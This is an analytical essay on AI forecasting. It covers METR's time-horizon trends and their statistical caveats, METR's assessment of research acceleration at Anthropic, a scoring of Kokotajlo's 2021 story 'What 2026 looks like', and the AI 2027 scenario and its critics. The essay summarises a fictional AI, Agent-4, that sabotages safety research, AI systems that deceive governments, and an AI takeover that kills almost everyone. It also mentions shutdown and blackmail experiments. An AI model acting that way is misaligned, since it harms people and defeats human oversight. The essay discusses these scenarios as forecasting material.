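Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Getting from one hour to 167 takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months, until mid-2029, if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 30 months, until August 2027, if it doubles every four.

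Both rates come from METR's data. Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central date, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven models.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks and estimates that makes the problem even clearer. The table uses METR's doubling times, and each date assumes a starting time horizon of one hour in March 2025.

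| Models included | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | March 2029 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | End of 2026 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than two years apart, although they come from the same measurements. The data can't show whether the recent speed-up will last. Someone who fits the whole series assumes that it is temporary, and someone who fits only the models since 2024 assumes that it will continue.

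The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, which moves the projected date for a month-long horizon from July 2028 to November 2027. The doubling time changed mostly because the estimated horizon fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-5.

The next year of results favoured the faster trends. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been about three hours in February 2026, and if it had doubled every four months, nearly seven hours. That month, METR measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of this interval is well above three hours. A working month is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours, so on the seven-month trend the horizon would now reach a working month in spring 2028 instead of mid-2029.

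### Tasks too short for the newest models

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* counts 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

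Time Horizon 1.1 was partly an attempt to fix this. METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. Paying a professional to spend several days on a test is expensive, and failed attempts don't count.

In a March 2026 note, Alexander Barry of METR worked out how much these weaknesses matter. He found that about 80% of the estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, just as the highest scores in an exam owe something to luck. He also tried leaving out the public tasks, which might have been in a model's training data, although Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

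| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Barry warns against relying on the exact corrections. The shape of the fitted curve also affects the result. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was better than the real one. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks. To fit those failures, the standard curve has to slope more gently, which raises it for long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its statistics that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

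Cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes sets the trend back by only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months, so these errors matter less for forecasting than they might seem to. But correcting the errors in task lengths would also make the recent trend less steep, because they had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of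 about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth in the two years after its release may have come from crossing this range, though that can't explain the growth from one hour to 12.

Other measures suggest that the acceleration was real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

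In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. The fastest trend in the first table reaches a 167-hour horizon at about the end of 2026. Nobody can resolve any of the three forecasts unless METR or someone else builds much longer tasks.

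### Half the time, or four times in five

An agent that fails half the time is useful if someone can check its work quickly, for example by running a program to see whether it works. In other work, an employer would want far greater reliability. The 80% horizon has doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, but in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so if both horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon.

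The gap has been wider for some newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Barry's note suggests that the standard curve exaggerates such gaps, and that other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder. If an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed amount, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon is shorter than that, as one would expect if some tasks are beyond an agent whatever their length, which GPT-5's results suggest.

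METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. So METR's data are least informative about the jobs where mistakes do the most harm.

### From test tasks to real work

Forecasters have used these horizons to predict when AGI will arrive, including in the AI 2027 scenario. To do so, they must assume that a system that can do month-long test tasks can also do month-long real work. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people were misreading METR's study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when it had little to do with AGI. METR agrees that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

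Much of the difference comes from what an employee already knows. METR's test-takers start each task without that knowledge, as a new recruit or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If this ratio held generally, a "one-month" horizon of 167 hours would correspond to 9 to 33 hours of work by someone who knew the project well, so a system with that horizon might replace one to four days of an experienced employee's time.

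Real work is also messier. It often has no automatic score, and other people and changing circumstances complicate it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But performance had improved about as fast on the messier tasks, with no sign of a plateau. METR's *Featured Research* describes a later study of nine benchmarks, in fields including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, that also found rates of improvement generally similar to the seven-month doubling.

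These results give some support to applying the growth rate from software to other kinds of work, but not to applying the horizons themselves. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in another job is 100 times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or nearly four years if it doubles every seven months.

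Automatic scoring can also make agents look more useful than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software that counts a solution as correct if the code passes its tests. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing code that recent agents had written, according to its *Notes*. An agent whose code passes the tests on 80% of the problems might therefore produce acceptable code for only about 40% of them. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback, which programmers normally get before anyone accepts their code.

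### The developer trial

METR has also tested the linking assumption by measuring whether AI saves people time. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI, as 3Blue1Brown recounts, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and outside experts had expected cuts of 38% to 39%.

The models of the time could already do many hour-long test tasks on their own, so a forecaster who relied on the time horizons would have expected AI to save the developers a lot of time. That may not have happened because these developers already knew their work well, while agents perform more like newcomers. The trial also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

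New data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that newer AI tools do make developers faster, so the slowdown doesn't describe current models. But METR could no longer measure the effect reliably in the same way because developers were opting out. Those who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to work without it, so a trial that loses them will tend to underestimate the benefit. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the real effect is that large.

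### METR's study of Anthropic

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a constant growth rate. If AI is speeding up AI research, as Good predicted, the line should bend upwards. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

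The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the central result that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years' progress in one. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

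The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have understated their ability, which would make later progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

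METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

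Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and making each employee 12 times as productive wouldn't make the company 12 times as fast, since researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. The developers in METR's trial had also misjudged much smaller effects.

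Figures for the amount of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before the introduction of coding agents, but The Decoder reports that the company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. If the time horizon had also begun to grow twice as fast, its doubling time would have fallen from seven months to three and a half. But the index covers one company's results on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that progress on messier work has sped up as much.

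### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

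The missing evidence matters because, according to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same speed. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely and raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

The time horizon results are much easier to check. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, but it publishes its data and analysis code, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to challenge the assumption about task length. Outsiders can't check the 80% that METR credits to AI or the missing evidence on bottlenecks, so mistakes there could go unnoticed.

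Outsiders would still know less without METR's access. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

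It seems reasonable to treat the Anthropic study as well-informed testimony. METR's record of publishing results that went against expectations, such as the developer trial, counts in its favour, as does the wide range it gave. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it can't answer a critic by producing the evidence. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because news of rapid progress may attract investors but also alarm regulators.

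Outsiders can test part of the testimony later if Anthropic releases three of the unreleased models, which it finished training between July and October 2026. They can then measure whether the models fit a trend almost twice as steep as the old one. If the models don't fit, METR's estimate was probably too high. If they do, the speed of progress will be public knowledge, but outsiders will still have to rely on METR's word for how much of it AI caused.

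## "What 2026 Looks Like", a story written in 2021

METR extended one measured series, but a scenario writer also has to decide what companies, governments and ordinary users will do, for which there is seldom a measured series. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI with one instalment for each year from 2022 to 2026. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, and wrote the story for a workshop on "vignettes", short accounts of how the future might go. The last of its five years is nearly over, so readers can now check almost all of it against what happened.

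### Writing the future forwards

Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could. He then treated it as fact, wrote the most likely continuation for 2023, and continued year by year. He pointed out that most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold.

Kokotajlo also chose a story because people usually argue about the future of AI in abstractions, such as whether one project or several will lead the field, and they may picture quite different worlds while using the same words. Another reason was that writing out a concrete case can change the writer's mind about how likely it is. He found the work humbling, because several times he kept an event that seemed implausible to him when he couldn't think of a more plausible one. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly.

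The part based on measurements came largely from Cotra's work. Kokotajlo extended her trends in the size and cost of models, but assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster than she expected in the near term and that companies would be slightly less willing to spend. He explained the rest in a 2026 interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. Developers could train a text-predicting model to hold a conversation. A chatbot could then write notes to itself while working on a problem, and several chatbots could divide up a task and check one another's work. He called this last arrangement a "bureaucracy", and developers now call it an agent framework. He assumed that each step would work, and in roughly the year he gave it. He says he was lucky with the exact years.

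The story stops in 2026 because Kokotajlo, whose median date for AGI was about 2029, found 2027 difficult to write. In his unfinished draft of that year, AI systems take over the world. He published the earlier years first and never went back to it. He later described the missing year in a comment below the story, because he thought many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. He added that the trends he started from already led to a takeover at about that time, so he hadn't written each year with a completely open mind about what would follow.

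### Ten claims against the record

The ten claims below include the story's best-known successes and clearest failures. They aren't a random sample, so the number that were right doesn't measure the story's overall accuracy.

| Year | Claim | Mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training the biggest models within about a year | Right | OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of over $2 billion a year |
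| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and no new model is substantially bigger | Unclear | The published markings disagree |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right | The controls had begun in late 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as many new factories open | Wrong | The shortage got worse and most of the factories were late |
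| 2024 | Excitement fades, and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong | Use kept growing fast |
| 2025 | Developers concentrate on making models run longer before answering, not on making them bigger | Right | Reasoning models and agents became the main route to better results |
| 2025 | AI reaches expert level at the board game *Diplomacy*, and the same methods lead to assistants | Wrong | AI reached that level in 2022, and assistants came by another route |
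| 2025 | Training a very large model takes a tenth of the computation it took in 2020 | Wrong | The saving was far larger |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right | More than a billion people use chatbots |
| 2026 | AI propaganda has helped to divide the internet into separate political territories | Wrong | No such division took place |

The prediction about running models for longer is the most impressive, because in 2021 most of the excitement was about model size. Kokotajlo also predicted that in 2025 researchers would set traps for AI systems, get alarming behaviour in some set-ups and the opposite in others, and persuade hardly anyone. This fairly describes that year's shutdown and blackmail experiments.

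Some of the successes look weaker on a close reading. Collier credits Kokotajlo with predicting training costs of more than $100 million in 2023. But Kokotajlo wrote "hundreds of millions", and Epoch AI estimates that even the largest training run had cost less than $100 million. The story also contradicts itself about model size. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, and in 2025 they "already" have trillions. Writing year by year is supposed to expose slips like this, but Kokotajlo missed it.

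He was too cautious about algorithms, as Cotra had been. A tenfold saving in five years is an improvement of about 58% a year. If efficiency tripled every year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the saving over five years was about 240-fold.

He was wrong about *Diplomacy*, a game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected developers to combine language models with the older programs that learned to play games, and to get useful assistants by training the result on more and more games. Developers did combine the two approaches, but they used mathematics, coding and web research as the training tasks. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he had overlooked the expense of processing so many images, and that he should have done some simple sums to check whether a company would make money from it.

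The propaganda claim is the biggest failure because so much of the story depends on it. In the story, by 2026 platforms and political campaigns use AI to study how people react and steer them towards approved opinions. The internet is split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. A Christian Coalition runs its own email, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo says he basically got this wrong. In 2021 many technology companies leaned openly to the left when deciding what users could post, and he assumed they would continue to do so with better tools. Instead, several became more neutral or changed sides.

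He also suggests that the effect might be as large as he feared without anyone realising, since the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. This may be true of covert persuasion, but everyone would have noticed the four territories if they had appeared.

Two smaller claims show how much a forecast's grade can depend on who grades it. Kokotajlo takes credit for predicting no self-driving cars. That was a reasonable description of 2023, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The story also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election, which she lost. Nothing else in the story depends on her victory, so a grader interested in AI could fairly ignore the error, but one checking whether events followed the story would have to count it.

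### The published marks

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to score the story's predictions. It rates 35 claims from the instalments for 2022 to 2024 on a scale from 0 (plainly wrong) to 2 (plainly right).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

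The share of claims marked right falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year's forecast builds on guesses about the year before. The evaluator thought the technical claims were more accurate than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

The evaluator spent about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims are too vague to be proved wrong, such as "the hype is building" in 2022. The evaluator gave high marks to the claim about the largest training run, and a reader pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as a close match. But Collier counts the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 as a miss.

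Several of the people involved were also close to Kokotajlo. The evaluator changed some marks after talking to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions. Collier had no such tie, but she marked the story in conversation with Kokotajlo. A stricter marker might well find fewer hits, although the main technical successes would still count.

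### Why detail persuades

The objection that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely rests on a simple rule of probability. If A and B are two events, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. People often judge A and B together to be likelier than A alone, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the conjunction fallacy.

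They tested professional forecasters as well as students. In July 1982 they recruited 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

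Each forecaster saw only one version. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that they therefore could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", a reading that would have excused their answers.

Tversky and Kahneman think the invasion raised the estimates because it supplied a cause. Suppose a forecaster believes that an invasion has a 1% chance, and that a break in relations has a 40% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is then 0.4%. But it is easier to imagine the invasion and ask what would follow, so the forecaster thinks of the 40% and gives a higher answer. Kokotajlo's method requires the same kind of thinking, since he had to imagine that each year had happened before he could write the next. A reader who finds every step natural may believe the whole story for the same reason.

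### Mostly right and entirely right

Take a story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of coming true independently of the others. The chance that all ten come true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

With 35 such claims, the chance that all of them come true falls to about one in 2,500. Nobody should have expected all of Kokotajlo's story to happen, and he didn't expect it himself.

The same assumptions also provide the best reply to the objection. On average, eight of the ten steps come true, and the chance that at least seven do is about 88%. A story that is almost certain to be wrong somewhere may still give readers a useful rough picture of the future.

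That reply depends heavily on the steps being independent, which they rarely are in a story. The separate territories and paralysed governments depended on the propaganda, so they had little chance once it failed to arrive. The technical claims didn't depend on it and mostly held up. Sarma and colleagues report a related dispute, in which supporters say detailed scenarios force critics to name the step they doubt, and sceptics answer that a chain of plausible steps can still be implausible as a whole. Both are right, and a critic who can't fault any single step may still reasonably doubt the ending.

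Writing a story can also be useful to its writer whether or not it comes true. When Kokotajlo's story reached 2026, he had to describe what chatbots would say about their own feelings to the millions of people who asked. He hadn't thought of this question before, so writing the story helped him identify a real issue several years early. He guessed that companies would train chatbots to deny having feelings, that users would find this boring, and that competition would produce chatbots with more interesting things to say. He now calls this partly right. Companies did begin with flat denials and have since taken different approaches, but Collier doubts that competition was the reason.

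### Scenarios for planners

Planners have long used stories in this way. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, described how a nuclear war might begin and continue, so that officials would think through decisions they preferred to avoid. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell gave its managers several accounts of the years ahead, including one in which oil-producing countries forced up the price of oil, as they did soon afterwards.

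Shell's planners offered several futures and didn't need to say which was most likely. Kokotajlo wrote only one and called it the most plausible he could manage, so his story is easier to check against what happened but more open to the conjunction objection.

Sarma and colleagues recommend the planners' approach for AGI. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure their planning without relying on any one date. They say officials should focus on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and lack an adequate plan, as they would for a conflict over Taiwan. Officials should also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own.

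A government that had planned around Kokotajlo's story in 2021 would have been ready for chatbots and useful assistants, but it would also have prepared for a propaganda crisis that mostly didn't come. That might have been sensible insurance. The advice makes exact dates less important, but money and attention are limited, so someone still has to judge which scenarios are probable enough to prepare for.

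Groups may be better than a single author at finding weak steps in a story. Avin considers role-plays, in which people act out a scenario together, among the most promising ways to explore the future of AI, as long as they are realistic and use data. A player who represents a government or a rival company can refuse to do what the plot requires.

### What novelists say about prediction

When an audience at the British Library asked in 2012 what the future might hold, the novelist Iain Banks replied that people often make the mistake of thinking science fiction writers know anything about it. Kim Stanley Robinson, who was on stage with him, agrees in Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*. He says science fiction writers model possible futures, describe how the present feels, and admit that they are guessing. He jokes that a futurologist charges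 $10,000 to tell a client to change a business plan, while a novelist charges $10 for something that could happen and is interesting to think about.

Kokotajlo instead tried to write what was likely, attached dates, and invited people to compare his story with what happened. Yudkowsky's warning that an author decides what happens in a story applied when Kokotajlo wrote this one in 2021, but he had no control over the events it predicted.

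Robinson also distrusts straight-line extrapolation, because few things in biology or human culture keep changing at the same rate. Kokotajlo's record only partly supports this view. The political trend he extended soon changed direction, but the trends in AI continued or went faster than he expected. Robinson prefers to look for the few developments with enough momentum to dominate a period. He praises Isaac Asimov, who in 1964 correctly predicted that population growth would be the central problem of 2014. Kokotajlo also correctly identified such a development, the progress of language models from predicting text to acting as agents.

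A hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. Robinson counted a little more than half of about 50 specific predictions by Asimov as right, a share similar to Kokotajlo's 19 out of 35. But Asimov was looking 50 years ahead, and Kokotajlo no more than three years in the instalments that the evaluator marked. The research firm Arb scored a different set of Asimov's predictions on the same 0-to-2 scale used for Kokotajlo's and gave him an average of 0.82, compared with Kokotajlo's published average of 1.43.

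### One good story among many

People write many stories about the future, and the ones that come true, like Shell's oil scenario, become famous and get reread. Suppose each writer has a 5% chance of matching the accuracy of Kokotajlo's story by luck. If five people write one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. If 50 people do, it is about 92%, so a success is very little evidence of the writer's skill.

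Probably few people wrote comparable stories in 2021. Kokotajlo complained at the time that hardly anyone did, and quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted a year-by-year account but said he didn't know how to write a plausible one. Kokotajlo also challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021. This is a fair answer to someone who mocks his mistakes with hindsight, but a poor one to someone who thinks a shorter forecast would have been better, because that person had good reason not to write a story.

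Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole technical sequence, although it may explain some of the dates. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her trust his later forecasts, and he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". The record is good evidence that he understood where language models were going over about five years, but no evidence that he can predict politics. It also gives only limited support to the takeover in his draft of 2027, because that would require AI systems to escape human control, and nothing in the published years tested that.

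A fairer test would collect all the AI stories from a given period that put dates on events, including the forgotten ones, and score them by the same rules. The evaluator tried to automate the work in early 2025 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no web access. The model was fairly good at finding claims (23 of its 29 were valid), but its scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale. Today's models can search for evidence and would probably do much better.

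## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Kokotajlo never finished the 2027 instalment of his 2021 story. He went to work at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley. There he and four co-authors covered the missing year at much greater length in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes step by step how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

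Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked full-time on the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, and Larsen had done AI safety research. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, made the forecasts of computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out the events, and on comments from more than 100 people. As in 2021, they wrote each period as a continuation of the last. After finishing the draft, they discarded it and started again.

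### The plot and its two endings

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are clumsy in mid-2025 but speed up its research by 50% by early 2026. In early 2027, its agents do almost all of its coding, and Chinese spies steal its best model. The agents become better at AI research than any person, and by late 2027 one called Agent-4 is making a year's worth of breakthroughs every week. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it safe. One employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

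If they vote to race on, Agent-4 builds successors that share its goals rather than its makers'. People hand over more and more decisions to AI, and robots start building factories that make more robots. America and China agree to put a single AI in charge, without realising that both countries' systems are already deceiving them. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

If the vote is to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. The resulting systems do what people want, though OpenBrain has too little time to be sure of this. *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that power in such a world would pass to a few dozen technology executives and government officials.

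The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario's disastrous race ending first. They tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't come up with world politics they found realistic. They thought the race ending was more likely, although Lifland puts the chance that an AI in that position would kill everybody below 50%, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources.

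### A most likely year, not a median

The title *AI 2027* refers to the year the team considered most likely, but by publication their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing and 2028 when they published, and Lifland's was about 2031. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, they left the story in 2027 partly because changing the year would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as a scenario faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

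A footnote gave the later medians, but readers could easily miss it. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* column, quotes Kokotajlo as predicting that AI agents would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". The team did not add a clarification to the front page until November 2025.

Lifland discussed how literally to take the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team tried to get the main developments right and filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, he put the chance that AI would end up with the particular goals they gave it at perhaps 10% or 20%. They also didn't want to choose the likeliest event at every step. If something startling has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest next month will never include it. But over the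 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%.

Lifland thinks they should probably have included more such events, although each one would have been easy to criticize. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to a single odd detail, but the story as a whole still has the conjunction problem that Tversky and Kahneman described.

Five supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, the speed of the final takeoff, AI goals and security. The team chose the date before making the forecast in the timelines supplement, though many readers assumed that the story was written around that forecast. In 2024 Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had hardly begun to train it for those. Lifland says the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late and mainly explained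 the team's reasoning, since moving the plot by a year would have taken too much work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines supplement, considered an early date less likely than the team did, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027*.

### Science fiction, as praise and as criticism

The *New York Times* columnist called AI 2027 "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction" and meant it fairly kindly. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon and thought such forecasting worthwhile, but he doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that the forecast didn't seem grounded in scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended reading it but noted that nobody can know the future.

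Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of language models, was much harsher in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called one step in the plot, the arrival of the model Agent-3, "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Agent-3 improves on its predecessor partly through "neuralese recurrence", which lets it reason in a richer form than written notes. Marcus complained that the story names such breakthroughs without explaining how to achieve them. He also pointed out that companies can generate practice problems in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to do this for questions such as how a war would go.

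He then multiplied the probabilities of eight necessary conditions, giving each a generous 5%, and got about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. This is a poor argument because he made up the 5%, and using 50% instead would give 0.4%, a hundred million times larger. He also treated the conditions as independent, but a world with superhuman coders is more likely than today's to produce superhuman researchers. Even a correct figure would apply only to the complete story, and superintelligence could arrive in 2027 without most of it.

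Marcus made the better point that the timelines supplement, which he called thoughtful, argued at most that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, while the story also needed AI to develop its own goals and choose to act against people. But his own forecast did badly. He expected agents like those in the story's first year to remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year.

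### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

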